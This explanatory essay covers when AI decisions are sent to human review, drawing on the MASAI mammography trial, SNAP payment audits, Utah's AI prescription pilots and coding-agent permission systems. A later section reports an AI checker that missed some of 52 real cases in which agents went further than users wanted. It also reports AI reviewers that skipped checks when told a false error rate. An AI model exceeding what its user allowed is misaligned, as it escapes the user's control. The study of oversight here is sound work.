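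MASAI's rule is more cautious than the one for fact-checking, because a radiologist still reads every scan and the AI decides only how much human attention each one gets.

| | AI support | Two readings without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Healthy women called back | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings | 82 | 93 |

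In the AI group, radiologists did 44% fewer readings, yet found 29% more cancers and called back almost the same number of healthy women. If a radiologist reads 50 scans an hour, this saves nearly 1,000 hours.

Finding more cancers at screening does not prove that fewer are missed. The trial's main measure was therefore the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening and before the next one, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without. The researchers had decided in advance to accept AI support if the rate with it was at most 20% higher than without it. The data are consistent with a rate anywhere from 35% lower to 18% higher,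 so AI support narrowly passed.

Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reported the result as fewer missed cancers. There were 11 fewer, but a difference of that size could easily be chance. The trial gives stronger evidence that adding the AI and removing most of the second readings did not cause a large rise in missed cancers. According to the university, many Swedish regions have already started to use the method.

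In the trial, sensitivity (the share of cancers found at screening) rose from 73.8% to 80.5%. Most of this rise comes from the 76 extra cancers found at screening. Even with 93 interval cancers instead of 82, the AI group's sensitivity would have been 78.4%.

It isn't clear what would have happened to many of those extra cancers if they hadn't been found. The trial assigned women to the two groups at random, so the groups should have started with about the same number of cancers. Adding the last row of the table to the cancers found at screening gives 420 with AI support and 355 without. Some of the 65 extra cancers would presumably have turned up at a later screening, and finding them early may have helped. Others might never have made the women ill. Doctors call finding such a cancer overdiagnosis. *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the trial measured neither overdiagnosis nor deaths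 from breast cancer.

The extra cancers were mostly small invasive tumours that had not spread to the lymph nodes, and the number of low-grade cancers confined to the milk ducts did not rise. But the largest increase among invasive cancers was in the lowest grade, from 67 to 100.

### How much of the gain came from routing

MASAI compared several changes at once with ordinary screening, so it can't separate the effect of routing from that of the AI's marks and scores. Routing reduced the radiologists' workload. The additional cancers were probably found more because of the other changes, since removing a second reader is unlikely to help radiologists find more. A trial in which two radiologists read every scan with the AI's help would show what the second reader still adds.

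Routing may have helped indirectly, though, by changing what radiologists expected. In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues explain that they showed radiologists the risk scores partly in the hope that high scores would make them more willing to call women back and low scores less willing. In the high-risk list, radiologists found one cancer in every 14 scans. Collecting the suspicious scans in one list may therefore be a more practical remedy for the low-prevalence effect than those tried in airports.

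The radiologists called back only 39% of the women whose scans the AI had rated extra high risk, so they were not simply following its ratings. In the interim analysis, 136 of the 189 women they called back from this group had cancer.

### Radiologists who gained nothing from AI advice

Two of the fact-checking researchers also worked on *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), in which 227 radiologists diagnosed chest X-rays with or without an AI's probabilities, and with or without the patient's clinical history. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. The clinical history improved their diagnoses, but on average the AI's predictions did not.

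Seeing the AI's predictions improved the radiologists' diagnoses when the AI was confident and worsened them when it was uncertain, and the two effects cancelled out. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own readings, even though both were based on the same X-rays. The same shadow on an image could mislead both the radiologist and the AI, so the AI's agreement should reassure the radiologist much less than a blood test would.

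A simple formula shows how these radiologists differed from the fact-checkers:

**log odds of p = b × log odds of x + c × log odds of s**

Here p is the probability the person settles on, x is the AI's probability and s is the probability based on the person's own evidence. If the two sources are independent and the starting odds are even, b and c should both be 1. In an earlier version of the study, the radiologists had b = 0.26 and c = 0.87, while the fact-checkers had b = 0.8 and c = 1.6. A radiologist with no leaning would treat an AI rating of 90% as if it were about 64%. A fact-checker whose own evidence justified 75% confidence would act as if it justified 85%.

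Both groups underused the AI. The researchers suggest that professionals did so because they distrust outside advice, although they know their own abilities, while amateurs are more open to advice but overrate themselves. This explanation is a guess, because it rests on only two experiments with very different tasks.

The radiology researchers conclude that most cases should go to the radiologist alone or to the AI alone, and few to a radiologist with the AI's help. This seems to contradict MASAI, but MASAI's AI marked a spot that the radiologist could inspect, whereas the chest X-ray AI gave only probabilities. MASAI also confirmed cancers by biopsy, while the chest X-ray study measured agreement with five experienced chest radiologists.

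A much wider body of evidence, a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, fits the chest X-ray result better. The experiments compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two alone. Measured against the better of the two, combinations tended to gain when people were better than the AI and to lose when the AI was better. In a typical example, the fact-checkers were right 68.9% of the time without the AI's ratings and 72.3% with them, while the AI alone was right 73.3% of the time.

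The meta-analysis is a good reason to doubt that adding a person always helps, but it is weaker evidence about routing, because in most of the experiments a person made the final decision in every case. The fact-checkers beat the AI only after the software took over the cases they handled badly. The MASAI trial can't show whether adding people improved on the AI alone, because it had no group in which the AI worked alone.

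### Errors the system is sure about

The weakness of routing by confidence is that confident errors never reach a person. With Sol and the routing rule, about 133 statements in 1,000 would still get the wrong answer, judging by the database. People would probably make 43 to 53 of these errors on the 139 statements they see. The other 80 to 90 would be Sol's errors on statements that nobody checked because its confidence was fairly high.

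The rule allows those errors because people would have made even more on the same statements. This makes sense if the AI's ratings are calibrated, but they can be miscalibrated without anyone noticing. The pneumonia program, for example, rated asthma patients as low risk. A hospital that used it to send only the doubtful cases to a doctor might have sent those patients home.

Ratings can also be right on average but wrong for a particular group. Suppose a benefits office has 1,000 cases that its software rates as 95% certain. The software gets 98% of 900 ordinary cases right but only 68% of 100 cases involving self-employed people. Overall, it gets 950 cases right, which matches the 95% rating. If caseworkers would get 80% of the self-employed cases right, sending them those cases would reduce the errors from 32 to 20, but the ratings give the office no reason to do so.

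Reviewing only the doubtful cases would never reveal this. The office also has to check a random sample of the cases that its software settles alone. If it checks 400 cases with a rating of 95%, it should find about 20 errors. If it finds 40, something has almost certainly gone wrong. It should then look at which kinds of cases the errors come from, because a problem that is modest overall may be severe for a small group.

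These checks have to be much better than ordinary review. Suppose the reviewers are right 85% of the time, whatever the software decides. In a sample of 400 cases with 20 real errors, they would report about 74 errors, most of them false alarms. The office might then conclude that its software had failed and give the work to less accurate people.

SNAP, the US food-benefit programme, has a suitable procedure for cases that caseworkers decide. Every month, states draw a random sample of households that receive benefits, according to *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026). Auditors then re-examine the files, interview the households and collect new information. This takes far more work than a routine check, but states need to do it only for the sample.

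MASAI used a different precaution, in which a radiologist read even the scans that the AI classified as safe. The interim analysis reports the results of those readings.

| AI score | Scans | Radiologists per scan | Cancers found | Readings per cancer found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 1 | 6 | about 5,100 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | 1 | 30 | about 210 |
| 10 | 2,875 | 2 | 208 | about 28 |

Leaving the low-risk scans to the AI would have saved another 30,464 readings and missed at least six cancers. At 50 scans an hour, radiologists spent about 100 hours on low-risk scans for each cancer they found in them. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much those women would benefit from earlier treatment, and on whether radiologists could find more cancers by spending the same hours elsewhere.

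Six is a minimum because it leaves out cancers that the radiologist also missed. A radiologist who knows that a scan has a low score, and who sees a cancer only once in 5,000 such scans, is likely to miss some. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading of mammograms*, a Norwegian study of the AI version used in MASAI, suggests looking for them among interval cancers. The AI gave its top score to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening but to only 45.0% of interval cancers. Under MASAI's rule, more than half of those interval cancers would have had only one reader. A newer version gave its top score to more of the cancers found at screening, but did no better on interval cancers.

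More readers would not have caught all of the interval cancers. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists looked again at the earlier scans of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers and found visible signs of cancer in only 37, or 31%. If the share was similar in MASAI, a perfect reader could have caught about 25 of the 82 interval cancers in the AI group. The others were probably too small to see or did not show up on a mammogram.

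### Sending the most harmful errors to people

The fact-checking rule counts every error equally. In medicine and welfare, an agency may want a person to review a case even when the software is very likely to be right, because a mistake would have severe consequences.

Suppose software makes two benefit decisions, each with a 97% chance of being correct. A mistake in one does $60 of harm, and a mistake in the other, which could make a family lose its home, does $10,000. Reviewers catch half of the errors, wrongly change 1% of correct decisions and cost $5 per case. For the small case, review prevents 90 cents of expected harm and adds 58 cents, so the benefit is far less than the $5 spent. For the large case, it prevents $150 and adds $97, which leaves a net gain of $48 after paying the reviewer. But if reviewers wrongly change 2% of correct decisions instead of 1%, reviewing the large case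 does more harm than good. Severe cases therefore need the most careful reviewers, because review by someone tired or poorly informed may be worse than no review.

Unequal harms also change which cases count as doubtful. In the model behind the chest X-ray experiment, a radiologist should report a disease if

**p / (1 − p) > harm of a false alarm / harm of a missed disease**

where p is the probability that the patient has it. If missing the disease is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the radiologist should report it whenever p is above 10%. The cases that most need a second opinion are then those near 10%, and a patient with a probability of 50% is an easy decision.

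Breast screening is an example of this. In MASAI's interim analysis, radiologists found cancer in only 28% of the scans that the AI rated extra high risk. A rule that called a scan healthy whenever cancer was less likely than not would have missed many cancers. MASAI gave the highest-scoring scans a second reader, which put the extra attention where a wrong decision was both likely and serious.

### Missed flags and failed corrections in food benefits

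SNAP also shows that a lot depends on what happens after cases are routed. From October 2027, states whose payment errors reach 6% of benefits must pay part of the programme's cost, and that share could exceed a billion dollars a year in some states. Many states therefore want experienced staff to check decisions before the money goes out. Chohlas-Wood used federal audit records to simulate three ways of choosing which decisions those staff check.

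In the first design, a statistical model ranks households by risk of error, and reviewers search the riskiest files. In the second, a language model reads each file and flags specific discrepancies, such as a payslip that doesn't match the income a caseworker entered. In the third, reviewers check the flags, then search the riskiest unflagged files.

The simulation assumes that searching one part of a file takes 10 minutes and corrects its errors half the time. Checking a flag takes 5 minutes and corrects a real error 80% of the time. The AI flags 80% of the errors it could detect, and 80% of its flags are real. These figures are assumptions, and nobody has yet shown that an AI can achieve them on real SNAP files.

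Among the 27 places that started at or above 6% (26 states and Washington, D.C.), ranking alone brought 25 below the limit, flags alone 19, and the combination 26. Where both ranking alone and the combination succeeded, ranking alone typically cost about seven times as much. Most of this difference arises because reviewers using ranking alone have to search each file for the mistake. Even if the ranking perfectly identified the files with errors, it would still cost about three times as much as the combination.

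When the agency uses flags alone, an error that the AI could detect is corrected only if the AI flags it and the reviewer fixes it. The main assumptions are that each step succeeds 80% of the time, so 64% (0.8 × 0.8) of these errors are corrected. If either rate drops to 60% and the other stays at 80%, the share falls to 48%. Which rate drops makes a difference only when ordinary searches follow the flags.

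| Assumption | Places below 6% with flags alone | Places below 6% with flags, then searches |
|---|---|---|
| Both steps succeed 80% of the time | 19 | 26 |
| AI flags only 60% of detectable errors | 17 | 25 |
| Reviewers fix only 60% of flagged errors | 17 | 24 |
| AI flags every detectable error | 21 | 27 |
| Reviewers fix every flagged error | 21 | 27 |

If the AI misses the only error in a file, the file has no flag but may still get an ordinary search. If a reviewer wrongly dismisses a flag, nobody looks at the file again. Having reviewers also search the unflagged parts of flagged files brought all 27 places below the limit, but usually cost more.

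The order of the work also matters. In five states, reviewers using flags alone reached the limit at lower cost than those using the combination. They started with the types of error that had cost the most in the past, while the others started with the households most likely to have any error. This supports routing by severity, at least when an agency can measure severity in dollars.

Some errors don't show in the file. If an applicant doesn't mention a second job, the documents can all agree, and the AI has nothing to flag. In California, flags alone quickly brought errors below 6%, but in Massachusetts the detectable errors ran out before the rate fell that far. When Chohlas-Wood assumed that the AI could also detect unreported information, flags alone were enough in all 27 places. When the AI could detect only mistakes in policy, data entry and calculation, they were enough in 14. A state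 could test which assumption is closer to the truth by running the AI on files that its auditors have already investigated.

Those audit records cover only households that receive benefits, so they would still leave out families whose applications the state wrongly refused, who are among the people with the most to lose. A state that chose which cases to review only to lower its payment error rate would have little reason to look for those families.

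## Prescriptions in Utah and actions by AI agents: reducing review over time

A routing rule depends on knowing how often a system is wrong, but a new system has no record from which to calculate this. One solution is for people to review every case at first and fewer as the record grows. Utah is doing this with AI systems that prescribe drugs. Many programmers similarly approve each of an AI agent's actions at first and later let it work without asking.

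### Acne prescriptions and renewals

On 5 October 2026, Nolla Health announced that Utah had authorised its AI to issue first prescriptions for acne. A patient answers questions and scans their face with a phone, and the app produces a treatment plan in 10 to 15 minutes. *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* (Sunil, 2026) reports that the AI can prescribe only treatments applied to the skin, and only for mild to moderate acne. It refers severe or complex cases to a doctor.

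ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) quotes the company's plan for reducing review. For the first 100 patients, two physicians separately review and approve every prescription before it reaches the patient. From the second stage on, the AI issues prescriptions itself, so physicians can no longer stop a wrong one before the patient receives it. In the second stage, which covers up to 500 patients, a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least once a week. In the third, a physician reviews a 10% sample each month, as well as every case that involves a side effect or a referral to a person.

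Utah's earlier pilot, with the company Doctronic, lets an AI renew prescriptions that a clinician has written. Its terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). The AI cannot start a new drug, change a treatment or renew controlled substances. It checks a prescription database and passes the case to a physician if it finds a newer prescription with a different dose. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI and can also refer it to a physician.

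| | Renewals (Doctronic) | Acne (Nolla) |
|---|---|---|
| What the AI may do | Renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days | Issue a first prescription for a topical treatment |
| Review before the prescription goes out | First 250 patients | First 100 patients, two physicians each |
| Review of every case afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Up to 500 patients |
| Later review | 5–10% of renewals each month | 10% each month, plus side effects and referrals |
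| Test for moving on | Lists agreement with physicians as a benchmark, without a pass mark | 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events, written state approval |

The renewal pilot has moved slowly. About three months after it began, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported that a clinician still had to authorise every request. Nobody had reported a serious safety incident, and Doctronic rated its AI's disagreements with clinicians as minor to moderate risks at worst. The state did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

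In April 2026, the state's medical licensing board strongly recommended suspending the pilot, according to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program*. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that it looked forward to involving the board more in vetting and overseeing such pilots. By October there were four pilots, which Bruce (2026) describes in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*.

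State and federal laws do not normally let AI programs handle prescriptions. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that Utah waived its restrictions for renewals and that the federal drug regulator has signalled it will not intervene. Companies operating under the waivers can still be held liable. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), Nolla's terms of service cannot exclude its liability for harm caused by the AI's output. The Doctronic agreement also protects doctors from becoming Elish's "moral crumple zone". The licensing division will not discipline a doctor merely for being the named prescriber on a renewal that the AI authorised, but a harmed patient can still sue the company.

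### What a clean record can prove

Suppose physicians review the AI's first 100 prescriptions and find no errors. If the AI's true error rate is e, the chance that n prescriptions contain no errors is (1 − e)ⁿ. An AI with a 3% error rate would make no errors in 100 prescriptions only about 5% of the time, so finding none is fairly strong evidence that the rate is below 3%. But an AI with a 2% error rate would make no errors 13% of the time, which is too often to rule out a 2% rate.

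This assumes that the physicians notice every error. If they catch only a share c of them, and raise no false alarms, the highest error rate that fits a clean record at 95% confidence is

**(1 − 0.05^(1/n)) / c**

| Patients reviewed, no errors found | Highest plausible error rate if reviewers catch everything | If they catch 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.9% |
| 250 | 1.2% | 2.0% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 1.0% |
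| 1,250 | 0.24% | 0.40% |

The 60% is only an illustration, but the table shows how much the results depend on it. Nolla's use of two physicians may help, but as with Uber's two reviewers, that depends on whether they miss the same errors. If their misses are unrelated, a clean record of 100 patients lowers the limit to 3.5% instead of 4.9%. Nolla could test this by adding invented patients to the queue, such as one whose answers mention an allergy to the cream the AI has proposed.

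Nolla can move on if physicians agree with 95% of its prescriptions. If they disagree with five of the first 100, the long-run rate of disagreement could still be about 10%. An AI with a long-run rate of 8% would have about an 18% chance of passing a test on 100 prescriptions.

Disagreement is also an imperfect measure of error. Doctronic's proposal to the state cites a study of 500 urgent-care cases in which its AI and the clinician made the same main diagnosis 81% of the time. When experts reviewed cases in which the two had differed, they judged the AI's performance better in 36.1%. So the physician is probably the one mistaken in some of the disagreements counted against an AI, and both will be wrong in some of the cases where they agree.

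The requirement of no serious adverse events adds little in the first stage because the physicians will have stopped any prescription they recognised as dangerous. A good result therefore reflects the combined performance of the AI and the physicians, but in the second stage the AI issues prescriptions alone.

All these limits also hold only if later patients resemble the early ones and the software stays the same. If the first 100 patients are mostly young adults with light skin, their results may be a poor guide to everyone else. If the company replaces the underlying model after the 500th patient, the record up to that point covers only the old version.

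Doctronic's record has to cover a much wider range of cases than Nolla's. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* reports that the program covers 192 drugs, so 250 patients with one renewal each would provide an average of 1.3 renewals per drug. A clean record could provide some evidence about common blood-pressure tablets but almost none about a rarely used heart drug. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Utah becomes first state to allow AI prescription refills* (2026) reports that physicians would review the first 250 prescriptions in each drug class, which would provide far better evidence, but the agreement with the state requires only 250 patients in total.

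### Rare serious errors and a short list of drugs

Even a good record provides little evidence about errors that are both rare and serious. If one prescription in 1,000 contains a serious error, there is a 61% chance that the first 500 contain none, and a 74% chance that reviewers who catch 60% of these errors find none in those 500.

Once review falls to a 10% sample, a serious error has a 10% chance of reaching a physician, who then has a 60% chance of noticing it. On average, about 17 serious errors would occur before a physician noticed one in the sample, which would take about eight months at 2,000 prescriptions a month. Physicians should find some errors sooner under Nolla's rule that they review every case with a side effect, provided that patients report their side effects and the harm appears quickly.

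The same sample is much better at detecting a general decline. If the overall error rate rose from 1% to 10%, the 200 prescriptions sampled in a month would contain about 20 errors instead of two, and the physicians would notice about 12.

Reviewing a sample of prescriptions is a weak safeguard against rare errors, so Utah's limits on what the AI may prescribe probably protect acne patients more than the review does. The best-known danger in acne treatment is isotretinoin, an oral drug that can cause severe birth defects. An AI limited to topical treatments cannot prescribe it, even if it badly misjudges a patient.

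The two kinds of protection can be roughly compared. If a short list of mild drugs makes the average error 100 times less harmful, the highest plausible error rate would have to fall from about 5% to 0.05% for review to give the same assurance. To establish that, reviewers who catch 60% of errors would have to check about 10,000 prescriptions without finding an error.

The short list protects less against wrong diagnoses. A cream that is harmless in itself can still delay the right treatment if the patient's rash isn't acne.

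A safe list is also harder to draw up for renewals. Doctronic's list includes the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, which can cause serious bleeding in a patient who should no longer take them. Refusing every doubtful renewal would also be unsafe, because a patient who runs out of a blood thinner may have a stroke. The state sensibly requires Doctronic to report how often physicians agree with the AI's refusals as well as its approvals.

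### Approving an agent's actions

AI agents raise the same problem on a much shorter timescale, since a coding agent can run hundreds of commands in an afternoon. The usual safeguard has been a permission request, in which the agent shows the user a file edit or a command that could change something and waits for a yes or no before going ahead.

In March 2026, Anthropic reported that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of permission requests. Like the Spanish police officers' 95%, this figure does not measure how carefully they looked. Users who reject a request may also have changed their mind about what they want rather than found a mistake.

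How habits change with experience is more informative. In a study of how people use its agents, published in February 2026, Anthropic found that new users of Claude Code let it run without individual approvals in about 20% of sessions. Among users with around 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is the work the agent does after one instruction.)

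Anthropic interprets this as a shift in how users oversee the agent as they gain experience, from approving each step to letting it work and stepping in when something looks wrong. Engineers call this moving from "in the loop" to "on the loop". This is plausible, but the higher interruption rate does not prove that experienced users are more vigilant. Users who approve every action have less need to interrupt, because they can stop the agent by refusing a request. The people who reach 750 sessions may also have been more trusting, or better at giving instructions, from the start.

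A user who watches an agent work may interrupt it too late, for example after it has deleted the wrong folder. The Uber reviewers who saw a case only after the software had blocked the driver had the same problem.

Developers have therefore looked for other ways to make unapproved actions safe. One is a sandbox, a restricted environment in which the agent can change only certain files and contact only certain websites. The agent can act freely inside the sandbox but needs permission to go outside it. Anthropic reported in October 2025 that sandboxing reduced permission requests by 84% in its own use. With that reduction, a user who would have spent five seconds on each of 1,000 requests could spend about half a minute on each of the remaining 160 in the same total time.

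Another replacement is a second AI model that checks actions before they run. Anthropic introduced this as "auto mode" in March 2026. In its tests, the checker wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 10% to 30%. The 93% approval rate doesn't show whether people would have caught more. If the checker blocks an agent repeatedly, the agent stops and asks the user, so a person still sees some of the difficult cases.

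### Why checking declines as errors become rare

It is tempting to blame users for approving too readily, but checking less is often sensible. *Counting the Bandages* shows why with a simple model of someone who searches a draft for an error. They are likely to find an obvious error in the first few minutes, and each further minute is less likely to turn one up. The total cost in time is lowest if they check for

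**κ × ln(q / q†) minutes, where q† = κ / (c − R)**

Here q is the share of drafts with an error, κ is the average time to find an error when there is one, c is the time lost if the error is missed, and R is the time to repair it. If q is below q†, it is best not to check at all. In the paper's example, κ is 5 minutes, c is 600 minutes and R is 10 minutes, so q† is about 0.85%.

| Drafts with an error | Best checking time | Catch rate | Errors that escape per 1,000 drafts |
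|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 15.8 minutes | 96% | 8.5 |
| 2% | 4.3 minutes | 58% | 8.5 |
| 0.5% | None | 0% | 5 |

When the system's error rate falls from 20% to 2%, the reviewer saves more than 11 minutes per draft, but just as many errors escape. A manager who saw the reviewer's catch rate fall from 96% to 58% might suspect laziness, even though the reviewer is following the model's recommendation.

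The calculation changes if errors mostly affect someone other than the reviewer. Suppose an escaped error loses the organisation or its customers 600 minutes but loses the reviewer only 60. For the reviewer, q† rises from 0.85% to 10%, so they would stop checking a system that is wrong 5% of the time, although the organisation would want them to spend about nine minutes on each draft. This may explain token review better than carelessness does. The model also leaves out the low-prevalence effect, so reviewers' catch rate could fall even if they kept trying.

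The paper then tested the idea with AI models (Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5) as reviewers instead of people. The models checked short financial briefs, each with nine figures from company accounts, and could look up the original lines one at a time. Their instructions stated what a lookup and a missed error would cost, and what share of drafts contained an error.

When the stated error rate was 2%, about three in four reviewers checked nothing. This was correct given the times they had been told, because a full check would have taken more than twice as much time as it saved. At 5%, where a full check would have taken about as much time as it saved, 54% checked every figure, and at 10% and above they all did. Hardly any reviewers checked only a few figures, although a single lookup caught about a third of the planted errors.

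The results were more worrying in another test, in which the researcher told reviewers that 3% of drafts contained an error when 30% did. The reviewers checked nothing in 29 of 40 drafts, and nine briefs went out with a wrong figure, compared with none when reviewers knew the true rate. Understating the error rate saved about 21 minutes of checking per draft but caused an average of 135 minutes of later harm.

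Whenever the reviewers looked up a line that exposed an error, they corrected it, so their only failure was not looking up those lines. Telling them to treat the stated record as unverified barely helped, because 26 of 40 reviewers described the 3% as unverified and then checked nothing.

People may respond quite differently. Their instructions do not usually state the penalty for an error, and they get tired, bored and embarrassed. The experiment also used only one model, and the errors were planted. The results apply most directly to organisations that use one AI to check another, as with the agent checkers described above. They also give reason to test whether a system's outdated reputation for accuracy does similar damage when people review its decisions.

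### The case for fewer reviews

A person who receives 1,000 permission requests a day cannot study them all, but if most are for harmless actions, removing those leaves more time for the rest. Anthropic's February study estimated that only 0.8% of agents' actions appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, a user could look closely at eight actions in every 1,000 and let the agent take the others without asking, since most of them could be undone. The figure is rough because an AI model classified the actions, but even if the true rate were five times higher, the user would have 40 actions to review carefully, which is still more manageable than rushing through all 1,000.

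Reviewing fewer actions more carefully catches more errors only if enough of the errors are among the actions reviewed. Suppose ten of 1,000 actions are harmful. A hurried user who reviews all 1,000 catches 20% of the harmful ones, or two. A careful user reviews only 160 and catches 70% of the harmful actions among them. The careful user does better if those 160 include at least three of the ten. If they include six, the careful user catches about four, but if they include only one, the user catches one at most.

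A good record can also justify stopping review. In *Counting the Bandages*, the AI that wrote the drafts made no errors of its own in 140 briefs, which suggests a true error rate below about 2.1%. A full check was worthwhile only if the error rate was above 4.5%, so the reviews could have stopped after about 67 clean briefs. In one part of the experiment, reviewers who didn't know this record checked every figure in 20 drafts and corrected nothing. The combined process cost 2.2 times as much as having a stronger model do the work alone.

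### The case against

The strongest reason for caution is that overestimating a system's reliability loses more time than underestimating it. In the paper's model, if a system is wrong 10% of the time, a reviewer who thinks it ten times more reliable than it is loses an average of 33.5 minutes per draft, compared with 7 minutes for one who thinks it ten times less reliable. An organisation that is unsure of the error rate should therefore keep checking for longer than its best estimate suggests.

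Choosing which actions to review is also difficult. If people review only actions that are hard to undo, an agent could make 50 small, reversible changes to a customer database, and nobody might notice the combined damage until the backups had expired. Reviewing only low-confidence actions could miss the same damage, because the agent might have high confidence in each change.

Reducing review also leaves less evidence to show whether the reduction was a mistake. When physicians check every acne prescription, their checks also provide an estimate of the AI's error rate. If they check only 10%, it takes ten times as many prescriptions to get the same number of checks. Users who turn off permission requests produce no record of checks. The saving is visible every day, while the errors may appear months later and affect someone else, so there will usually be more pressure to cut review than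 to restore it.

A company could resist that pressure by deciding in advance when to bring back full review. For example, it could return to its first stage whenever it replaces the model. At Nolla, two physicians would each check 100 patients again, which would take about 17 hours in total if each review takes five minutes. This would be enough to catch an update that gets one prescription in ten wrong, but it would probably miss one that makes a serious error in one prescription in 1,000.
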